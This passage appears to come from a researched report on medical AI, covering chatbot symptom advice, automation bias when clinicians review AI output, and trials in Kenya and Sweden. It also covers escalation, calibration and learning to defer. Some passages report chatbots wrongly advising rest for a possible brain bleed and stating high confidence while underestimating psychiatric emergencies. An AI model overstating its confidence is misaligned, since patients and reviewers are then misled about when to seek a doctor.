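Small differences in a message can also change the advice. Two people described similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o, which correctly advised one to seek emergency care but suggested that the other lie down in a dark room. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, contrasts their phrases, "worst headache ever" and "terrible". But in the transcripts, only one of them mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, so the messages differed in more than wording. If the chatbot asked every user about this warning sign, its advice would depend less on how each person phrased the message.

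Some participants narrowed the conversation by asking questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" The models also made mistakes. One recommended both a partial American phone number and Australia's emergency number to someone in Britain.

Participants then had to choose among the models' suggestions. These averaged 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One of the study's doctors, a GP, writes in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants did not always notice or remember the right diagnosis when it came up.

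The models' scores on medical exam questions did not predict these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. The researchers also replaced the participants with an AI playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants, and their results on a given case poorly predicted how people would do on it.

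### Newer models and real patients

The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and the three models it tested are now old. OpenAI told CNA Lifestyle that it had retired the model in the study and that its current models are significantly better at health questions, citing internal data. The answers themselves probably are better. OpenAI grades its health model with HealthBench, which scores responses against physicians' criteria. But a better answer helps only if the patient takes in the important part, and failing to do so was the Oxford participants' biggest problem. The GP quoted in Business Standard believes newer versions have the same problems.

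A larger trial in China could help settle this. Syfrah (2025) lists it as completed in July 2025, with a target of 6,360 adults. Each participant read one of 48 cases, made a first guess, and then tried again with either DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, or a search engine. Comparing the two guesses should show how much each tool adds to what people already know. The registry record has no results yet, and one exclusion rule may bias the results in DeepSeek's favor. The researchers exclude search engine users who finished in under three minutes and DeepSeek users who finished in under six, which removes more of the hurried DeepSeek users.

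Most tests of 2026 models have not involved human users. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), for example, sent patient-style messages to five recent models to examine how the models judge urgency.

In one study with real patients, Google's chatbot took medical histories from 98 people before their appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, the chatbot's suggestions matched the confirmed diagnosis in more than half of cases. Interviewing patients addresses the problem of missing symptoms directly. But by the rule of three, having no safety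 stops in 98 chats is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The study had no comparison group, Google's parent company paid for it, and every patient was about to see a doctor.

Tools built to assess symptoms may do better than general chatbots because they usually take the user through a set of questions. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of one such platform. The study examined both what patients intended to do and the care they went on to get, and found that patients were less uncertain and used services more appropriately after using the platform. This is more direct evidence for relying on AI than any exam score.

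### What a layperson can check

A woman who receives a letter from a heart clinic can ask a chatbot to explain it. She can compare the explanation with the letter, look up unfamiliar words, and use her next visit to ask about anything that seems wrong. If she asks the chatbot to help her prepare questions, a poor one wastes a minute of the appointment. She can reasonably use a chatbot in these ways without a clinician, provided the appointment is soon enough for her condition.

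Even a simplified medical letter is not entirely easy to check. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of 138 articles on public uses, found that researchers usually measured simplified medical text by how readable or understandable it was, not by whether patients' health improved, though an explanation can be easy to read because it leaves out worrying information.

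A patient at home can't check a chatbot's assurance that her chest pain is harmless, because ruling out a heart attack usually takes an electrocardiogram and blood tests. The pain may also fade while the damage continues. A patient who stops a blood thinner on a chatbot's advice may likewise feel well until she has a stroke.

People may not notice the difference between these uses, because a bad answer can be as pleasant to read as a good one. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three favourably. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. The panel was tiny and its lay members were mostly young Europeans, but the Oxford study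 is consistent with these findings. Its GPT-4o users were more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although they had made no better decisions.

A patient can act more readily on a chatbot's advice to seek care than on its advice to stay at home. If it sends her to hospital, a clinician there will examine her and can catch a mistake, though she will lose some hours and may face a large bill. If it tells her to stay at home, nobody examines her. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* points out that mistakes about urgency can reach patients with no clinician in between.

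Teaching people to make this distinction seems possible, though the effect so far is modest. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. People who watched a short animation rated their intention to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions at 2.42 out of 5, compared with 2.69 for people who saw a set of images. These ratings measure intentions, and people might act differently in an emergency, such as when they have chest pain at night.

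### When AI is the only care on offer

Advice to use a chatbot only to prepare for and understand a doctor's visit does little for people who can't see a doctor. They may end up with AI alone, as Leanna Knight warned at the AMA's June meeting. In Hindustan Times, Rajiva Gupta argues that India must avoid AI-only care for people who cannot afford a doctor. But he also wants AI to explain health information in familiar languages and extend primary care where specialists are scarce. The people with the least access may also get worse answers. The review of chatbot uses found that English output was generally more accurate and comprehensive than Chinese output.

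Supporters reply that withholding AI harms these patients too. If chatbots are taken away, a wealthy patient can still call her doctor, but a poor one goes back to searching the web or guessing.

Simple arithmetic shows when the benefit outweighs the harm. Let b be the share of people who make the right decision about a symptom with neither AI nor a doctor, a the share who do so with AI alone, and d the share who do so with a doctor. Among people who rely on AI alone, let s be the share who would otherwise have seen a doctor. AI increases the number of right decisions if the gain to people who had no doctor exceeds the loss to people who gave one up:

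(1−s)·(a−b) > s·(d−a)

Rearranging gives

a−b > s·(d−b)

With invented values of 45% for b, 55% for a and 85% for d, AI does more good than harm as long as s is below 25%. If a is no higher than b, as the Oxford results suggest when the alternative is a web search, AI has no benefit to offset the loss from the visits it replaces. The formula treats all wrong decisions as equally bad, even though a missed heart attack matters more than an unnecessary trip to a clinic.

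Nobody has measured s well. Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit because of an AI answer, so s isn't zero, but the finding doesn't show how many of those visits were necessary. A company can improve both sides of the calculation by having its assistant ask about warning signs and direct people to care they can afford, such as a free clinic, a nurse's telephone line or a pharmacist.

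A ban would be hard to justify on this evidence. It would deprive people without a doctor of explanations they can check, along with unverifiable reassurance, and many would go back to web searches that serve them no better. The critics' stronger worry is that insurers and governments might stop paying for doctors in poor areas once everyone there has a chatbot. A patient's right to consult AI about her own body does not justify that, because she would not have chosen to give up the doctor.

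## Does a clinician's review catch the AI's errors?

Three of the four positions depend on a clinician checking the AI's work at some point. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, observes that these arrangements rely on people to review AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong output or by overruling a correct one. In the warfarin example, the clinician's review did more good than harm only if she caught at least about a quarter of the wrong doses, even though she rarely changed a correct dose to a wrong one. Researchers have measured both kinds of failure, mostly on test cases, and a few have also tracked patient outcomes.

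### Errors planted on purpose

The most direct way to study automation bias is to give doctors advice that the researchers know is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, saw the model's unaltered advice, while the other half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

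Doctors offered sound advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases without errors, it was right in only about 62% of the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors in the second group never saw the errors. The effect on those who did was probably larger.

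The comparison group had good advice, though, so part of the gap may come from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. To show that bad advice does harm, researchers have to compare it with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites similar findings for older breast-screening software, whose incorrect prompts led readers to miss cancers they had spotted without it.

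Experience helps, but not enough. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested the ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience:

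| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If reviewers of warfarin doses performed like these mammogram readers, only the very experienced group would clear the threshold of about a quarter. But checking doses is a different task, and a wrong mammogram rating is not always dangerous.

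Doctors seem to do better in some real settings. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation on heart tracings, and clinicians caught the error in about three-quarters of cases. But in 10% of cases, patients received heart rhythm drugs and anticoagulants they did not need, and anticoagulants can cause serious bleeding.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI for diagnosing lung disease from tissue samples, in which pathologists did better still. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. By the researchers' strict definition, a pathologist did harm by adopting the AI's mistake in 12 of those 120 readings, a far smaller share than the mammogram study would suggest.

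The difference may be due to how hard the work is to check. A pathologist can look again at the area of tissue in question, whereas a BI-RADS category is partly a matter of judgment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. This supports sorting decisions by how easily they can be checked, but it also means that human review is weakest on the hard-to-check, high-stakes decisions for which people most want it.

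### Hurried reviewers and rare mistakes

Clinicians usually blame missed errors on lack of time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested this with pathologists and found the purest form of automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, possibly because the sample had too few cases to show a difference. But pathologists who were short of time moved closer to the AI's wrong answers, so their mistakes may have been worse.

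In laboratory studies, time pressure lasts about an hour, and the participants know they are being studied. A doctor who has to approve forty warfarin doses a day faces the same pressure every day, and the errors are much rarer. If the software gets one dose in 200 wrong, she sees about one wrong dose a week. By then she has approved nearly 200 correct ones and come to see checking as a waste of time.

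Experiments with planted errors can't reproduce normal conditions well. When half of the AI's advice is wrong, as it was for one group in Pakistan, an attentive doctor has a fair chance of becoming suspicious. The lung trial was closer to normal, with about one error in 44 readings, and its low rate of harm suggests that pathologists catch at least some rare errors. The evidence would be more convincing if they had maintained that low rate for a year without being observed.

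### Doctors who ignore good advice

Doctors also overrule AI when it is right. A report on the *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. The AI model was better than 78% of them at separating abnormal chest X-rays from normal ones. But showing the radiologists its output did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight, which Rajpurkar calls "automation neglect".

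Something similar happened with chatbots. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned American doctors to diagnose cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it (not a significant difference), while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Some doctors may not have known how to question the model well, and others may have stuck with a diagnosis they had already made.

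In a summary of the August essay in JAMA, Epocrates reports that 75% of studies on algorithmic advice found some reluctance to use it, strongest among experts. This reluctance may partly explain the mammogram results, since a very experienced radiologist may catch more of the AI's errors because she pays less attention to it. If so, she will also reject more of its good advice. A less confident doctor may accept more of the AI's advice, both good and bad, particularly if she worries about how jurors would view her for overruling the software.

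Ideally, a reviewer would accept the AI's advice only when it was right, but measures that increase trust tend to increase it for wrong advice too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 34% of the time, or 77% if the model also gave a source that supported its answer. But when the physicians had been right and the model was wrong, a supporting source cut the share who kept their answer from 92% to 35%.

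Whether those citations are worth having depends on how often the model is right when it disagrees with the doctor. Let q be that share, leaving out the cases in which both are wrong. Citations gain 43 points when the model is right and lose 57 when it is wrong, so they help if

43q > 57(1−q)

which gives q > 57%. With a good model, that is easy to meet. But the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with supporting sources may have differed in other ways. Physicians had also rated the sources themselves, and a doctor who is inclined to agree with an answer may be more generous about whether the source supports it.

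Citations made checking easier in Ahuja's tests on financial documents, but these physicians became much worse at rejecting wrong answers when a citation seemed to support the answer. A clinic that adds citations to its software should therefore measure whether reviewers open the cited sources.

### Better than the doctor, worse than the software

Supporters and opponents of human review often cite the same research because they compare the doctor-and-AI pair with different baselines.

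Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right and a doctor working alone gets 75. When the doctor reviews the AI's answers, she corrects 5 of its 10 errors but changes 8 of its 90 correct answers to wrong ones. Together they get 87 right, which is 12 more than the doctor alone but 3 fewer than the AI alone.

A person working with AI often seems to do worse than the better of the two would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI in many fields. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium-sized gain. But in the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The team found the same pattern in a 2024 analysis, largely of older kinds of AI.

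Rajiva Gupta reports in Hindustan Times that an analysis of 52 studies found clinicians performed about seven percentage points better with AI than without it. Fewer than half of the clinician-AI pairs did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. The studies vary so widely that the average is a poor guide to any one clinic. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction for the analysis, with only limited human checks.

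In more recent trials, doctors and AI have worked together better, but the doctors haven't clearly improved on the AI's own performance. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors saw the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both groups diagnosed better than doctors using conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone.

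The right comparison depends on what the review is for. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI tool for its doctors should compare doctors with and without it. If the question is whether to keep a doctor checking software that could act alone, the doctor and software together have to outperform the software alone, and the seven-point gain is irrelevant. The August JAMA essay's case for AI working alone is a fair reading of the averages, but it would be rash to apply it to a task on which nobody has compared AI alone with a doctor using AI.

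Most of these results also concern average accuracy, and few studies weight errors by the harm they would do. A doctor who wrongly overrides the AI in eight easy cases but corrects five errors that would have been fatal lowers average accuracy and saves lives. A doctor could also raise average accuracy while causing more harm.

### MIRA's 311 simulated cases

The strongest recent evidence that AI can do a doctor's thinking on its own comes from MIRA, an AI agent that works inside a simulated hospital record system. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested MIRA on real emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a public American dataset. A second AI played the patient, answering from the documented history. MIRA could take a history, order blood tests and scans, make a diagnosis, prescribe drugs and arrange surgery.

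MIRA and two groups of physicians diagnosed 311 cases under the same conditions. MIRA was right in 87.8% of cases, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a mixed group of six, most of them still in training. MIRA made about 30 more correct diagnoses than the board-certified group.

The task suited MIRA. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), referees of an early version objected that the team had removed patients with ambiguous diagnoses, that every case belonged to one of eight conditions, and that the simulation was "optimized for an AI agent not a human". They also worried that the models grading MIRA's work came from the same family as its own, GPT-4o. The team answered some of these criticisms, for example by adding the board-certified physicians. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita (*Lekarze kontra sztuczna inteligencja.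 Nowe systemy zaskoczyły skutecznością*) that MIRA's lead came mainly from conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis. The paper adds that MIRA ordered about twice as many blood tests as the doctors.

However, MIRA's underlying model is already out of date, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, so a newer one might do better. The article also reports that blinded specialists found no dangerous drug interactions in MIRA's plans.

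Nobody reviewed MIRA's output before it became final, so the study can't show whether a reviewer would have caught its roughly 38 wrong diagnoses. If physicians' mistakes were independent of MIRA's, the board-certified group would have diagnosed about 30 of those 38 cases correctly. But both struggled with pneumonia and urinary infections, so their mistakes probably overlapped, and a reviewer would probably have caught fewer than 30. She would also have had to recognise that she should trust her own judgment over MIRA's in these cases.

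### What happened to patients in Kenya

A correct diagnosis in a simulation doesn't show that real patients would benefit. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task and seldom looked at patients' outcomes. Two studies from Kenya are therefore especially useful.

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. In 2025, Robert Korom and colleagues at Penda and OpenAI reported on AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during the visit. The clinician made the decisions and the AI reviewed them, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement. The tool gave a yellow or red warning if it found a problem and otherwise stayed in the background. The clinician could reject the warning.

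The researchers compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had AI Consult and others did not. Independent physicians then rated a sample of the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These results depended on Penda encouraging its staff to use the tool. The study did not show a clear difference in how patients fared. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in the result.

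A 2026 trial in Kenya found that AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure, according to Hindustan Times. Many people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the diagnosis, and a better diagnosis does little for a patient who cannot afford the drug, so the result does not necessarily mean that the AI's corrections were mostly trivial.

But treatment failure is also hard to study when it is uncommon. Suppose treatment fails for 4% of patients and AI reduces that to 3.4%, a worthwhile gain across a country. A trial would need about 15,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. A non-significant result may therefore mean that AI had no benefit, or that the trial was too small to detect a modest one. Researchers need fewer patients to detect a change in diagnoses, because diagnostic errors are more common than treatment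 failures.

Doctors in ordinary practice may also be less easily swayed by AI than those in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could barely distinguish doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot, even in the sections on diagnosis and treatment. The doctors evidently did not copy its assessments wholesale. But they may also have ignored the chatbot when it was right, and the comparison would not reveal a few dangerous errors that they accepted.

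### Dividing the work in Swedish breast screening

AI can also help by directing human attention. Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although the great majority show no cancer. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or AI-supported reading.

The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans. In results published in 2025, radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44% fewer readings. The rate of false alarms was about the same in both groups.

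Some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, so counting interval cancers is more informative than counting all the cancers found. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening appointment. They include tumours that the radiologists missed and fast-growing ones, so a rise would suggest that one reader was not enough. In January 2026, the researchers reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's test for showing that AI-supported reading was no worse. It is not yet known whether fewer women will die with AI-supported reading.

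MASAI succeeded using software that directed a second radiologist to the women most likely to need one, and no one approved or rejected the AI's diagnosis in each case. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly found that human-AI pairs tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the researchers could not show that dividing the work caused the improvement. Rajpurkar would go further and have AI read the X-rays for which its confidence is high. Radiologists would read the rest and see the AI's reading only when they were unsure. MASAI did not test this, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

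The Swedish approach may be difficult to copy elsewhere. Breast screening already had two readers per scan, so it could spare one, and the programme had years of records from which to learn what high-risk scans look like. A warfarin clinic usually has one reviewer. The clinic could still use a risk score to decide which patients she reviews for ten minutes and which for thirty seconds, provided the records contained whatever put the high-risk patients in danger.

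### Whether reviewers keep their skill

The AMA's "qualified human" has to be able to do the work unaided, and constant use of AI might erode that ability. In a study published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect at four Polish colonoscopy centres where doctors had begun using software that highlights possible growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres adopted the software.

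The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of colonoscopies done without AI. The researchers suggested that doctors had grown used to the software's help and were less attentive without it.

The study was not randomised, so the doctors' later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Critics noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after AI arrived, so the doctors may also have been more tired or rushed. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of later patients, a smaller share than they had found without it before. This supports the critics, because either the software did not help or the patients or workload had changed.

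Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. The study still justifies watching for the problem, but a randomised trial would give better evidence. In the meantime, clinics can have each doctor do some work without AI and track the results. The concern is greater for trainees, who could finish training without ever doing the task alone, and so never learn to do it without AI. Judging by the mammogram results, they are also the most likely to accept a wrong suggestion.

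### Ways to design the review

These studies suggest several ways to make a clinician's review more than a signature. For a warfarin clinic they might look like this:

| Design | What the clinic does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge first | The nurse asks about new medicines and notes the dose she would give before seeing the software's | Takes nearly as long as working without AI |
| AI checks the human | The nurse sets the dose and the software warns her if it sees a problem | She may ignore a correct warning |
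| Independent second reading | A pharmacist who has seen neither dose works out her own for the riskiest patients | Needs a second clinician |
| Warning signals | The software marks the doses that it or another model doubts | Reviewers may relax when they see no mark |
| Approval of a finished case | The software interviews the patient and drafts the plan, and a doctor approves it before the patient hears it | The doctor sees only what the software asked about |

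Judging first protects against automation bias most directly, because the nurse has already committed to a dose before she sees the software's answer. She can move on if the two doses match and give the case more attention if they differ. The software would make her work more accurate this way, but not much faster. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors improved whether they saw the AI's opinion first or second, so a clinic may not need to insist on the order for every decision.

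Warning signals may help physicians catch an AI's errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and its advice on three of them contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light may work less well outside the experiment, because other models can easily spot an error that a researcher has written into good advice. On a hard case, they may all make the same mistake as ChatGPT, and the light would then be green.

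In 2025, Google tested having physicians approve cases prepared by a restricted version of AMIE, its medical chatbot. The chatbot interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios but could not give them individual medical advice. It drafted a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient, which a primary care physician later edited and approved. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and other physicians did the interviews under the same restriction. Independent assessors rated the chatbot's interviews and draft plans more highly than the clinicians', and overseeing a case took less time than a full consultation would have.

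This is a practical way to stretch a doctor's time, since nothing reaches the patient until she approves it. But the patients were actors, and the chatbot may have looked better because the human interviewers were not used to working under such a restriction. The doctor also depends on the chatbot's questions. If it does not ask about falls, her file still looks complete and she has no reason to go back to the patient. Her review would be safer if she could contact patients and the clinic had her do so in a few randomly chosen cases, even when the file looks fine.

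A clinic can measure whether its own review works, whatever the design, by adding a few wrong doses to the reviewer's queue, blocking them from reaching the pharmacy, and counting how many she catches. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. Physician agreement rates like Utah's don't measure this, because nobody knows which of the approved outputs were wrong. With 50 planted errors over a year, a reviewer who caught 30 would almost certainly be above the threshold in the warfarin example, and one who caught five would almost certainly be below it. The clinic would also need to count how often she changed a correct dose. If she fell short, the clinic could give her fewer cases or a better way to check them before deciding to drop the review.

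## Can dangerous cases be recognised in advance?

A clinic that gives its reviewer fewer cases has to choose which ones she sees. If it chooses badly, she spends ten minutes on a healthy patient while the software handles a dangerous case alone. Patients who use a chatbot without a doctor also depend on it to recognise when they need one.

### Lists, hard stops and thresholds

The simplest method is a fixed list of drugs, patients or tasks that the software may not handle. It checks each request against the list and sends any match to a clinician. Legion's ban on renewing benzodiazepines works this way. Anyone can read such a list and test whether the software follows it. But whoever writes the list has to know the dangers in advance, and a list of drugs alone misses risks that depend on the patient. If apixaban is not on the list, the software will handle a request for it even when the patient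 is a woman who fell twice last month.

Hard stops depend on what the patient reports. The software asks about warning signs such as suicidal thoughts or pregnancy, interprets the replies, and hands the case over if it finds one. This fails if the software does not ask, the patient does not mention the problem, or the software misses it in the reply.

ChatGPT Health has a similar safeguard, a banner that links to a suicide crisis line. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts, each written in 16 versions. Ten of the descriptions did not trigger the banner in any version. The banner appeared for all 16 versions of a message from a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. It did not appear for any of them when the researchers added normal test results, which have no bearing on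 his risk of suicide.

The third method uses the model's confidence. The model gives each answer a confidence score, and the system passes any case below a threshold, say 95%, to a clinician. This can catch dangers that nobody thought to list, provided the model is less confident when it is wrong.

### One thousand requests

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 requests, of which 20 are dangerous and need a doctor. Its sorting system correctly sends 18 of those 20 (90%) to the doctor, but also wrongly sends 245 of the other 980 (25%). The doctor therefore receives 263 cases, and the system leaves 737 to the machine, including 2 dangerous ones.

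Only about 7% of the escalated cases needed her. This share, the sorter's positive predictive value, is low mainly because dangerous cases are rare. Doctronic's AI escalated a similar share of requests in Utah, but physicians there judged most of the escalations appropriate.

The clinic can make the sorter more or less cautious. The middle row of the table below shows the example above, and the other two rows use invented figures for the same 1,000 requests.

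| Setting | Dangerous cases escalated | Other cases escalated | Total for the doctor | Dangerous cases left with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 14 | 98 | 112 | 6 |
| Middle | 18 | 245 | 263 | 2 |
| Cautious | 19 | 441 | 460 | 1 |

Moving from the relaxed to the middle setting requires about 38 extra escalations for each additional dangerous case included. Moving from the middle to the cautious setting requires 197 extra escalations to include one more, which costs $7,880 at $40 per review. That may be worth paying to prevent a death, but only if the doctor recognises the danger when the case arrives.

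If she catches 60% of the dangerous cases she sees, as the careful reviewer did in the warfarin example, she misses about seven of the 18 in the middle setting, which is more than the sorter missed. If the heavier workload in the cautious setting lowered her rate to 55%, she would catch slightly fewer dangerous cases than in the middle setting (10.5 instead of 10.8). A clinic in this position would do better to help her examine the escalated cases than to send her more.

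The clinic may never learn about the two cases left with the machine, since spot checks would probably miss both.

### What a confidence figure is worth

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers to which it attaches 90% confidence, about nine in ten should be correct. Suppose a well-calibrated model handles 1,000 cases:

| Stated confidence | Cases | Expected errors |
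|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 6 |
| 95% | 300 | 15 |
| 70% | 100 | 30 |

Handing uncertain cases to clinicians reduces the model's errors, but also the number of cases it handles. If the model handles all 1,000 cases, it makes 51 errors. If clinicians take the 100 least certain cases, the model makes 21 errors in the other 900. If they also take the 300 cases with 95% certainty, it makes 6 errors in the remaining 600.

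Good calibration is not enough to separate dangerous cases from safe ones, though. A model that assigns 95% confidence to every case and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which cases to hand over.

The right threshold depends on the stakes and on the doctor. Let p be the model's confidence in a case, L the loss from an error, c the cost of the doctor's time, and h the chance that she gets the case wrong. Handing over is worthwhile if the expected loss from leaving the case with the machine exceeds the cost of giving it to her:

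(1−p)·L > c + h·L

Dividing by L and rearranging gives

p < 1 − h − c/L

With c at $40 and h at 1%, the confidence threshold is 98.96% for a warfarin error costing $100,000 and 59% for an acne cream error costing $100. So the clinic should demand far more confidence for warfarin, and the model's confidence figures have to be accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

Chatbots are a long way from recognising dangerous cases in advance. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) asked each chatbot to judge the urgency of 112 written psychiatric cases and rate its own confidence. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency, so flagging the less confident answers would have caught none of those errors.

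Averages can also hide poor calibration. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research in which a model's confidence looked accurate overall but was misleading for conditions under-represented in its data, and deferral did harm for those conditions. A clinic should therefore check calibration separately for its rarer and more dangerous diagnoses, even though it will have few cases of each.

### Learning when to hand over

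A fixed confidence threshold does not account for h, the doctor's own chance of error, which varies from case to case. Researchers working on "learning to defer" try to account for it. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the approach to Madras and colleagues in 2018 and to Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. Developers collect past cases for which they know the AI's answer, the clinician's answer and the correct answer. They train a second model on these cases to predict whether the AI or the clinician will do better on a new one. This model might assign a case to the AI even when the AI is only 80% sure, if clinicians usually do worse on similar cases.

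Until recently, researchers rarely tested the idea with real clinicians and usually simulated the human answers instead. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI help. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI 92.3%.

Ordinary learning to defer, which chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist, reached 92.0% accuracy, no better than using the AI for every case. Adding a third choice, a radiologist who also sees the AI's reading, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a human. The sorter did just as well when it was given only the condition in question, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, as when it also had the AI's output. For these X-rays, a short list assigning each condition to one of the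 three choices might therefore have worked as well as a more elaborate system.

The gain is large for such a small dataset. The researchers also had to pool the radiologists' readings into one composite reader, so the sorter was not tested on any individual doctor's strengths and weaknesses. They found the same ranking on two larger datasets, but they simulated the radiologists' AI-assisted answers in both.

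Clinicians may also make mistakes when the AI withholds a prediction. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians decided how to treat simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. Withholding the AI's potentially harmful predictions reduced the damage from automation bias overall, but clinicians more often failed to give a treatment the patient needed. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A handover message should therefore state what the software could not rule out.

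Sometimes the software only needs more information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) separates asking the patient for it from handing the case to a clinician. If a patient's INR is unexpectedly low, asking about missed tablets takes almost no effort and may make a handover unnecessary.

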